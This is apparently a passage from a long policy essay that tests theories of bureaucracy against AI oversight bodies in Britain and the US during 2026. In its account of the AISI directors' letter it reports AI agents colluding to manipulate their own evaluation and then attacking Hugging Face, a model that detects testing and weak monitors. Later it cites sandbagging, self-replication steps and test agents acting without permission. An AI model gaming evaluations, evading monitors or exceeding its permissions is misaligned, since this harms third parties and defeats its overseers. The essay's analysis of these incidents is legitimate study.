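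This has at least two possible explanations. AISI's directors may have bid for the work and lost, in which case the Treasury bargained harder than the sponsor in Niskanen's model does. Or they may not have wanted it, since running a national disease-surveillance system is the kind of large operational job that officials in Dunleavy's model avoid. The bids to the Treasury would show which explanation is right, but British governments don't normally publish them.

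Niskanen's prediction about suppliers fits the evidence better. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. At face value, that is twice the public money going into the lab, though the credits probably cost the companies much less to provide. The two companies are thus supporting a government programme against AI-enabled threats while AISI, another part of that government, examines their models. They may be doing this to fight disease, to win goodwill, or to get British scientists used to their products.

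### The letter of 29 November 2026

A month after the Budget, De Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about recursive self-improvement. They argued that AI companies were handing more and more of their research to AI while people were becoming less able to check it.

Much of their evidence came from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Faisal (2026) points out in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that nobody has independently audited either figure. According to ai-monitor's German summary, *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the letter also included an estimate by METR, an independent testing organisation, that models were improving about twice as fast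 as before because of this automation. METR based its estimate on the companies' internal data.

The evidence on oversight was more worrying. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and people look at only about 50 of every 100,000 records that an automated monitor flags. AISI's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave little reason to think that AI could make up for the lack of human review. The model missed 19 per cent of known safety violations when it reviewed another model's work, and 51 per cent when it could also read that model's written reasoning. It suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, which makes its good behaviour in tests less informative.

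De Zoete and Burnikell also described an incident in July. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

AISI also measures models' hacking ability by the length of the cyber tasks they can complete on their own. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and more than fivefold at the faster one. AISI found that the strongest models released since February were improving faster still.

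From this the directors concluded that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Their forecast was much more tentative. They called themselves highly uncertain, limited the forecast to "the current course", wrote that capabilities "could" outrun oversight, and described the consequences for harm as "potentially significant". The passages Faisal quotes contain no date or probability.

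The AI Security Institute published a longer explanation, its *Technical primer*, on the same day as the letter. The primer says there are reasons why progress "could slow down as well as speed up". Neither Faisal nor ai-monitor reports a similar remark from the letter, but both were picking out its most striking passages. The directors would be unlikely to have released the primer on the day the world's press was reading about them if they had wanted to hide the reassuring half of the argument.

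Neither writer mentions a request for money or legal powers. Faisal quotes the directors at length and ai-monitor goes through their argument point by point, so both would probably have noticed one. But a warning can support the case for more work even if the directors don't request it. According to ai-monitor, the directors explained that companies use their best models internally for months, to build the next generation, before any government tester sees them. A minister who accepts that will naturally wonder whether AISI should test models earlier, which would mean more testing.

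Burnham responded by giving AISI new tasks. The Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that Burnham was offering the institute's expertise to other countries. GAIN therefore holds for the letter, at least in status and influence.

### What the order of events can show

The letter, the directors' starkest public statement, came just after the Treasury had allocated the October funding, too late to influence that decision. This counts somewhat against the idea that AISI times its warnings to budget decisions.

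This is only modest evidence, however. Officials can brief ministers privately for months before a Budget, and the public sees little of what they say. A director who wants money in the next Budget also has reason to start building the case soon after the last one. There is also a simpler explanation for the timing, which is that recent events would have led honest officials to write in November too. Hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits, and Burnham thought AI tools had probably helped them. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI had also, for the first time, rated one of its models "High" for AI self-improvement.

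A fairer comparison is with what the AI Security Institute (AISI) published twelve days before Healey announced the money. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), released on 12 October, warned that AI progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk" and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. It also set out which new practices AISI thought most urgent. This is roughly what Niskanen meant by officials trying to shift the demand for their work.

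But the same authors wrote that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. They were following up a commitment Burnham had made in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards standards for the most capable systems. So the sponsor asked for the work before the bureau advertised it, and the Treasury had probably settled most of the Budget before 12 October. The tone sharpened in November, after the money was secure, whereas a budget maximizer would have sharpened it beforehand.

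### Ministers' other sources of evidence

The best evidence for the model is that AISI helps to produce the estimates of danger on which its own funding depends. The government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists Jade Leung as both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. A prime minister who wants advice on whether AISI is worth its budget will therefore get it partly from AISI.

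Even so, alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026 also came from outside AISI. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the October money to the pressure these incidents put on governments. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded by calling for an international treaty. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had also warned of autonomous systems that might evade human control, as a member of the House of Lords recalled in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

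MI5 may have its own interest in such warnings, and AI companies' staff may overrate what they build. But Coxon was giving up a job, and a minister can see a break-in at Hugging Face without AISI's help. AISI may still have influenced its budget, but it is difficult to say how much of the £120 million came from its persuasion, because the government would have had reasons to spend more on testing even if it had never heard from the institute.

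Ministers also value AISI for reasons unrelated to fear. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall promised not to "stymie business with unnecessary red tape", then immediately cited AISI's expertise as one of Britain's advantages to people deciding where to build AI businesses. HM Treasury argued that the security money would give investors the confidence to build in Britain. On this view, AISI is partly a way to reassure companies and the public without passing many laws. This is consistent with the model, since the sponsor's valuation can rise for any reason. But it weakens the link between budget and alarm, because an institute that frightened investors away would undermine one of the reasons ministers fund it.

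### Testing without powers

AISI advises on AI but does not regulate it, so if its staff find that a model is dangerous, it is up to others to act. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators would do the regulating, informed by AISI's findings.

AISI's staff wrote publicly that they were not trying to impose requirements, even though a licensing scheme would bring inspectors, lawyers and a much larger budget. Their restraint may not be evidence against the budget-maximizing model, because they work for ministers who had promised light regulation, and civil servants who publicly demanded a licensing law would be contradicting their own government. A better test would be whether AISI's directors refused such powers if ministers offered them.

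That occasion may be getting closer. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack, or whether it was considering new legal requirements. It also asked how confident ministers were that developers were testing their models properly before release.

While testing is voluntary, AISI also has to keep the companies' goodwill. It has research agreements with some of them, including Google DeepMind, and without access to recent models it would have little new to tell ministers. A budget-maximizing director therefore has to please both ministers, who may pay more for alarming results, and companies, which might prefer AISI to keep the most embarrassing ones quiet.

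Leaver's theory of officials who avoid complaints predicts that AISI would warn about AI in general but go easy on individual companies. The November letter is evidence against that. De Zoete and Burnikell named OpenAI's newest model and gave its failure rates as a monitor. They also pointed out that OpenAI had missed a five-day plot by its own agents, and showed how few of the flagged records at Anthropic a person ever sees. Some of this was probably public already, which would have made it safer to repeat, but the test results were AISI's own. Either the directors did not expect the companies to retaliate, or they thought Burnham needed to know regardless.

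### Findings that lowered the estimate of danger

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published reassuring results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account of trends in its testing, covered two years of work from November 2023. AISI examined whether a model could copy itself across the internet without anyone asking it to, which would make it very hard to shut down. Models were getting better at some of the necessary steps in controlled environments, but AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world at that time. A summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, also highlights the findings on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test to hide an ability. Some models could sandbag when a tester told them to.

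These findings fit poorly with the budget-maximizing model. Self-replication is among the most frightening things an AI system could do, and few people outside AISI could have contradicted a more alarming conclusion. A bureau that exaggerated whenever it could get away with it would very likely have reported one.

The Trends Report's reassuring finding counts slightly against budget maximization in its plain form, which predicts that officials will stress danger. It is only weak evidence because the overall picture was still one of rapidly improving models. A defender of the model could reply that the reassurance was partial. The report described a capability that was rising but had not yet arrived, which is a good reason to keep paying people to watch it. An occasional calm finding also makes the alarming ones more believable, which helps funding in the long run. This is possible, but a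 version of the theory in which alarming and reassuring results both serve the budget is less useful, because no result that AISI publishes could count against it.

### Bureau-shaping or reputation

Bureau-shaping fits the AI Security Institute (AISI) better than budget maximization does. The institute is fairly small, employs specialists, and is close to the centre of government. It has stayed out of enforcement, and much of the operational money in the October package went elsewhere. It also describes shaping global policymaking as part of its work, which is the sort of interesting, high-status task that Dunleavy thought senior officials wanted.

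However, ministers designed most of these features. They decided that other regulators would handle AI and chose which programmes to fund in October. Shaw showed that managers at New Zealand's social welfare department had pressed to get rid of their routine work, but there is no comparable evidence about AISI. Its staff also spend much of their time running evaluations, which a bureau-shaper would rather give to a contractor.

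Carpenter's reputation theory explains more of the directors' own choices. It predicts careful claims about anything outsiders can check and bolder ones about the distant future. The letter roughly follows that pattern, with exact percentages for GPT-6.2 Astra and an undated forecast about losing control, although the directors hedged the forecast so heavily that it was hardly bold. The theory also explains why the AI Security Institute (AISI) shares so much of its work. AISI released parts of its evaluation software in June 2026, and it has agreements to work with Germany and with Australia's own institute. A budget maximizer would be wary of sharing this much, because Niskanen's take-it-or-leave-it offer works only while nobody else knows what the output costs. Anyone who can run AISI's tests has a good idea of how much staff time and computing power they take.

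Officials who care about their reputation should also admit mistakes that others are likely to discover. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in August 2026, when its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

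The approach seems to have worked. ai-monitor stressed that AISI was not an activist group and described the letter as strikingly sober. Denmark's *Jyllands-Posten* went further, with a headline about the directors and their colleagues that read *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* ("They know the most about AI safety in the world") (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026). Such praise gives AISI some protection against a future chancellor looking for savings and gives its warnings more weight.

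Among the self-interested explanations, concern for reputation therefore fits AISI's behaviour best. A simple wish to get the answer right fits about as well, because honest researchers would also hedge their forecasts, share their tools, report their accidents and publish results that disappoint people. The two motives would lead to different behaviour only when accuracy and reputation conflict, for instance if AISI found that one of its well-known warnings had been wrong and that nobody outside had noticed.

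The standards AISI is due to publish before the Miami meeting will provide some evidence about the other theories. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk, and AISI's staff will have to suggest who those experts should be. A budget maximizer would write standards that only a large government institute could apply. A bureau-shaper would leave the routine checks to private firms but still decide what counts as a good check.

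## The American testing centre and the security agencies: who gets the task

British ministers have raised AISI's funding several times. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has had the same small appropriation for three years, and in 2026 its staff lost much of their influence over how the government tests frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, gained much of that influence. President Trump's order rearranging the work came with no new money, so a theory about budgets explains little of the contest. Wilson's theory that agency heads want undisputed control of a task is more useful.

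### CAISI's budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and the same in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The money was part of a larger sum for AI work at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's instructions, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Congress thus set a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI, so NIST's managers could spend less than $10 million on it.

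The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. That includes a temporary $5 million, which is half of a $10 million loan covering two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of AISI's yearly budget.

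Proposals to raise the figure are easy to misread, because Congress funds agencies in two steps. It first authorizes money through a law that sets up or continues a programme and states how much it may receive. It then appropriates money through a spending law that lets the agency draw on the Treasury. An agency with $100 million authorized and $10 million appropriated has $10 million to spend.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a bill that would make CAISI permanent in law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte proposed an amendment raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee put off changes to the funding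 level. Authorization only permits spending, and the money for 2027 depends on a separate spending bill. The Senate's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

### Who asked for more

In the budget-maximizing model, the head of the bureau asks for more money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, sent to Congress in April 2026, contains the administration's formal request for CAISI. The request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. It was the only programme increase NIST listed, and the same plan cut most of the agency's other work. NIST's total budget would fall by 28 per cent, even excluding one-off projects that members of Congress had added the year before.

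That looks like a successful bid by CAISI's managers, but we can't tell from the figure what they wanted. The Commerce Department and then the White House budget office bring a request into line with the administration's priorities before Congress sees it (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Officials also can't easily tell Congress in public that the president has asked for too little. CAISI's managers may have wanted $27 million or $80 million, or they may have cared more about who would give them orders.

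Most of the larger figures came from outside the executive branch. IFP estimated the staff and computing power CAISI would need for each task it had been given in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and compared the result with AISI and other testing organisations. It estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The administration had prepared its $27 million request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out, and IFP thought these models had made the need more urgent.

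| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| $15 million | IFP's figure for 2026, including the loan |
| $20 million | The sum that Obernolte's bill would authorize |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI |
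| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organised a letter asking the House appropriations committee for more money for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). Twenty-six organisations signed it, including Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and IFP itself. ARI had organised a similar letter the year before. OpenAI also asked policymakers for more money for CAISI, according to ABC News.

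Niskanen expected a bureau's suppliers to support it, and some of these signatories could be suppliers. Under NIST's plan, about $5.9 million of the $16 million increase would go to outside research contracts, grants and other services, and universities and AI research groups could compete for some of that money. This explanation doesn't work for OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests. Its executives may think that a competent federal tester would make stricter laws less likely, or simply that somebody in government should understand the technology.

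Members of both parties were willing to pay more. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that CAISI needed more resources because people who can test AI models earn much more in private companies. NIST had budgeted about $144,000 or $169,000 a year for most of its new scientific posts, while IFP's estimate assumed $195,200. Obernolte supported his case by citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before the hearing. The legislators were asking for a bigger CAISI largely because of what companies had told them, which the budget-maximizing model doesn't predict.

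### The order of 2 June 2026

In the spring, CAISI's claim to its task seemed secure. In May, NIST announced agreements under which it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had made CAISI the companies' main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. On paper, this arrangement is close to what Wilson meant by autonomy.

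The NSA's claim to the work was older, though. In September 2023 its director, Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center to help protect the AI used in national security systems and by defence companies. That was about five weeks before the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum that divided the work. The institute would deal with the companies and coordinate voluntary testing, and the NSA would develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks.

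Mythos and GPT-5.5 upset this arrangement because they were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. IFP describes a hurried response in which the White House set up a task force while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Trump then signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The table shows how the order divided the main tasks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps organisations such as hospitals and water companies defend theirs.

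| Agency | Main tasks under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to find software flaws and coordinate repairs; design the testing framework with the same two agencies |
| NSA | Help to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities; decide, through its director, which models count as "covered" |
| CISA | Issue cyber-defence instructions to civilian agencies; help states, rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools |
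| NIST | Advise the other three on the tests and the framework, through the commerce secretary |

A covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that the agencies set in secret. A company that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the company then jointly choose those partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure and could use the model to find their own weaknesses.

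An earlier draft of the order would have given the Commerce Department less. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft left the commerce secretary off the list of people to consult, and the version Trump signed added the secretary. The draft had also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. Somebody evidently thought the commerce secretary's right to be consulted was worth having, even though the order funded none of the new work. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Treasury had not requested anything specifically for the clearinghouse in 2027.

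The framework is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers could decline to take part. But they may not feel entirely free to do so, because the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was also working with companies on safety measures it kept secret, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy.

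### The halt on CAISI's reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI because of growing national security concerns. CAISI's staff had been told to stop publishing their evaluations of frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, protested on 26 June in a letter to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported its new role, but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". His office announced the letter under the blunter title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

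Budd argued that the reports helped American companies. CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and businesses could use that research to avoid choosing an unsafe model. CAISI had released its latest DeepSeek evaluation on 1 May, less than six weeks before the Journal's story.

The halt also contradicted what the administration had told Congress in April. Its request for CAISI included $5 million for research and publishing evaluations of frontier models. NIST proposed to measure CAISI's success by the number of evaluation reports it published. CAISI would publish eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for the July hearing, still listed the money for publishing six weeks after the Journal's story.

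A security motive is plausible, because attackers can learn from a detailed report which model to use, and foreign developers can learn what American testers look for. According to ABC News, critics of CAISI's closer ties to the White House suspect another motive, that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. That fits poorly with the reports Budd mentioned, since DeepSeek's American competitors welcome criticism of it. It would fit better with reports on American models, which CAISI had just agreed to test before release. Officials could have had both motives, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

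Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the reports had not resumed by November. CAISI could still publish guidance on how to test models, but not the results of its own tests. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift uses Trump's term "super intelligence", so it must have come out after the renaming order of 29 September.

### A new reporting line

CAISI was poorly placed to resist because it had little leadership of its own. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since done both jobs.

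Reuters, summarising a report by The Information, said on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer. Each official described the move in a way that favoured their own side, as either Lutnick willingly sharing control or the White House having to step in.

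The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. CAISI formally remained part of the Commerce Department, so Congress would still fund it through NIST while people outside NIST directed at least some of its work.

Some observers told the Associated Press that a place closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since Kratsios had already told Congress that CAISI needed more money. A budget maximizer would gladly accept such an offer, but an official who wanted autonomy would hesitate, because the extra money would come with supervisors who decide what the staff may say. Several people have left CAISI this year, but we can't count their departures as support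 for either theory without knowing why they left.

### What the NSA gained

The NSA's clearest gain is that its director now decides which models are covered, and so which companies the government asks for early access. That decision is the first step in the main federal process. Under an earlier arrangement, the agency was one of several contributors and tested models for cyber risks.

The NSA also gained access to advanced models, though this gain was less secure. On 5 June Trump signed a second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The memorandum also gave the AI Security Center a role in helping companies protect data centres and advanced AI. Yet later that month, parts of the NSA lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a supply-chain dispute involving the company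 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). By late August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not say which companies had joined the testing programme.

Early access to new AI models is more useful to the NSA than to a standards agency. The NSA spies on foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws can help with both. Its officials would have reason to want the newest models even if nobody had asked them to judge safety. This benefit falls outside the budget-maximizing model of bureaucracy because it wouldn't appear in any budget.

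Secrecy has grown too. The tests and the threshold are classified, and the White House hasn't published the framework. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The article compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, the NSA has some of a regulator's influence without the public rules, published decisions and appeals that normally limit a regulator.

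Nobody outside government can tell whether the NSA also gained money or staff, because its budget is classified and the government publishes only combined totals for many intelligence agencies. The June order relied on existing funds, but Congress could have secretly added more since then. Niskanen's theory is therefore almost impossible to test on the agency that gained most from the government's concern about AI. Wilson's theory is easier to test, because a president usually has to put in writing who is in charge.

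GAIN holds for the NSA in tasks and access. INFLUENCE is much harder to support. DiMolfetta's June article mentions a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defence. But the warning came three weeks after the order gave the NSA its role. If NSA officials lobbied for the role, they probably did it in classified briefings, where the public could not see the lobbying or any exaggeration in it.

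The encryption scare at the end of the year shows the same difficulty. From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages and payments private. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, and the matter stayed secret for months before the NSA issued a public warning in early December.

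The long delay in warning the public is some evidence against INFLATION, because an agency that wanted to frighten people would probably not have waited. But in Niskanen's model officials only have to convince their sponsor, and the president's staff had known since the summer. Better evidence is that the alarm started with the companies. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and added that the threat was not immediate.

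### The argument for giving the task to spies

The security agencies have a serious case for doing the testing, apart from any status they would gain. To judge whether a model is dangerous in a cyberattack, a tester has to know what skilled attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is secret. A good test might use a software flaw that the government has found and not disclosed. A tester without clearance would have to use published flaws, which may be described in the model's training data. Keeping the tests secret also stops developers from tuning a model to pass them.

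VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for weaknesses and handle an encryption emergency. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, where much of the world's most advanced code-breaking is done. By comparison, CAISI's entire request for 2027 was for 34 more posts. Publishing the details of an encryption weakness before it is fixed could also do great damage. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work.

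This argument is strong for codes and cyberattacks, but frontier models raise other dangers. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), CAISI had been testing models for chemical and biological risks as well as cyber ones, and coordinating other agencies with knowledge of those risks. The order defines a covered model by its cyber abilities alone, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not qualify for the 30-day review. If the need for secret knowledge had been the only reason for the new arrangement, the White House could have given cyber tests to the NSA and left CAISI free to publish on everything else.

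Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts keep them from depending on AI companies' money. They do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would not be fully independent. Their checks would still be better than none, and would answer the objection that only people with clearances can do the work.

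### CISA, a security agency that lost out

Fear of cyberattacks does not reliably enrich security agencies. The administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting CISA by about $707 million, and Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) noted that this followed a similar effort the year before. MeriTalk reported that CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. According to IFP, the agency still lacked access to Mythos weeks after the model's release, although its job is to protect the country's critical infrastructure.

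The White House budget office accused CISA of having been "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems, and said the cut would return the agency to its core mission. Republicans had long objected to CISA's work on false information about elections. The president's staff were therefore judging the agency by an old political dispute, and evidence about AI was unlikely to change their minds.

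The administration wrote this budget before Mythos appeared, and Congress may reject the cut, so the proposal doesn't prove that officials ignored the new danger. The June order is better evidence of what CISA gained. Trump gave the agency several urgent tasks, with 30 days to complete most of them, and no new money. He also told it to help small hospitals and local utilities obtain advanced models, though CISA itself had recently struggled to get one. The order would disappoint a budget maximizer. It would also disappoint an official who wanted autonomy, because CISA shares most of the work with the NSA, the Treasury and various White House offices.

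The NSA and CISA could both point to the same threat, but only one of them came out stronger. Expertise probably explains part of the difference, and political trust much of the rest. A theory in which a warning automatically raises a sponsor's valuation of a bureau's work doesn't explain this difference, because a sponsor can take the danger seriously and still not want to fund that particular bureau to deal with it.

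### Superiors who can silence a bureau

In both Niskanen's model and Miller and Moe's version of it, a bureau deals directly with its sponsor, and nobody in between can silence its officials. CAISI deals with both Congress, which provides its money, and the White House, which can tell its staff what to work on and whether to publish. The White House can therefore keep CAISI's evidence from Congress.

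The result can be too little testing, the opposite of the error that threat inflation causes. Take the earlier example of a sponsor who conceals its demand and bargains well. If the true value of testing, a, rises from 100 to 120 but the testers are not allowed to publish the evidence, the sponsor may still believe it is 100. It then buys 20 evaluations when 25 would be efficient, even if the testers are honest and the sponsor is careful.

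In CAISI's case, Congress had other evidence. Obernolte offered his $100 million amendment after the halt, and the Hugging Face attack gave him a better argument in July than most CAISI reports could have. Outside groups also kept pressing for more money. CAISI therefore had broad support from universities, companies and members of both parties, the kind that Carpenter linked to independence. The White House still took closer control within a few months. Carpenter's departments had built their reputations over decades, whereas CAISI was less than three years old.

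The interests of a bureau's officials are the main reason to suspect exaggeration when the bureau speaks freely, but the president's interests matter at least as much when the White House decides which findings the public may see. The president's interests can favour reassurance about American models as easily as alarm about Chinese ones. Congress will also have to decide CAISI's next budget without much of the evidence it would normally use. In April, NIST proposed measuring CAISI's output by the number of evaluation reports it publishes. The halt has reduced that output to zero, however many models CAISI's staff are testing.

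## Political entrepreneurship: Rishi Sunak, the Bletchley summit and its successors

Theories about bureaus explain little about the people at the top of a government. A prime minister does not depend on grants, and can raise a bureau's budget or silence its staff. But prime ministers have limited time and public goodwill, and one who spends both on an issue that others have ignored is acting as a political entrepreneur. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, is the best-known example in AI. Three years after his summit at Bletchley Park, Andy Burnham, from the rival party, made a similar bid for British leadership on AI.

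### Dahl's mayor and Kingdon's window

The idea of political entrepreneurship owes much to Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of power in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl noticed that most citizens use little of the political influence they could have, because they would rather spend their time and money on other things. A skilful politician can therefore start with a little influence and build it into a lot. Dahl's main example was Richard Lee, who lost two elections for mayor before winning in 1953. Lee made rebuilding the city centre his cause when few voters were asking for it, and won over business leaders, Yale University and federal officials one group at a time.

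John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains when such efforts succeed. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and found three largely independent processes. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with, often after a disaster. In the second, specialists work on their favourite policies for years, whether or not anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, changes of government and swings in public mood. A policy window opens when an event or a new leader makes action briefly possible. Someone then has to join a ready-made policy to the problem and to politicians who have a reason to act. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of a later return, which may be a better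 job, a policy they believe in or the pleasure of taking part.

Kingdon's entrepreneurs can be lobbyists, academics or civil servants, but here a political entrepreneur is a politician who invests time and reputation in a neglected issue, hoping to gain votes, office, status or policy. A minister who reads out a prepared statement about AI doesn't qualify, because he or she has invested almost nothing. A minister who joins a debate after every rival has joined doesn't qualify either, because the issue is no longer neglected.

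### Credit claiming, conviction and hosting

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew described credit claiming as acting so that voters or other politicians believe you personally brought about something they value. A congressman claims credit when he announces a federal grant for a local bridge, even if an official in Washington had already approved it. The congressman took no risk beforehand, whereas an entrepreneur takes the risk first and may never get the credit, as happened to Lee in his first two campaigns.

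Politicians can't easily claim credit for preventing a disaster, because voters don't see a disaster that didn't happen. A politician who warns about AI and wants credit will therefore want something visible to point to, such as an institute or a signed declaration.

Conviction is harder to separate from entrepreneurship, because the policy itself may be one of the rewards an entrepreneur hopes for. A prime minister who sincerely fears AI and spends six months organising a summit is both a believer and an entrepreneur. Observers can tell the motives apart only when the other rewards, such as votes and publicity, disappear, because a believer will keep working on the issue after someone who wanted votes has moved on.

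Countries also seek status by hosting events, and officials may pursue that status under any leader. London won the 2012 Olympics under Tony Blair's government and hosted them under David Cameron's. If Bletchley was mainly a bid for national status, Sunak's own ambitions matter less, and his successors should have wanted similar status for Britain.

### Sunak's six months

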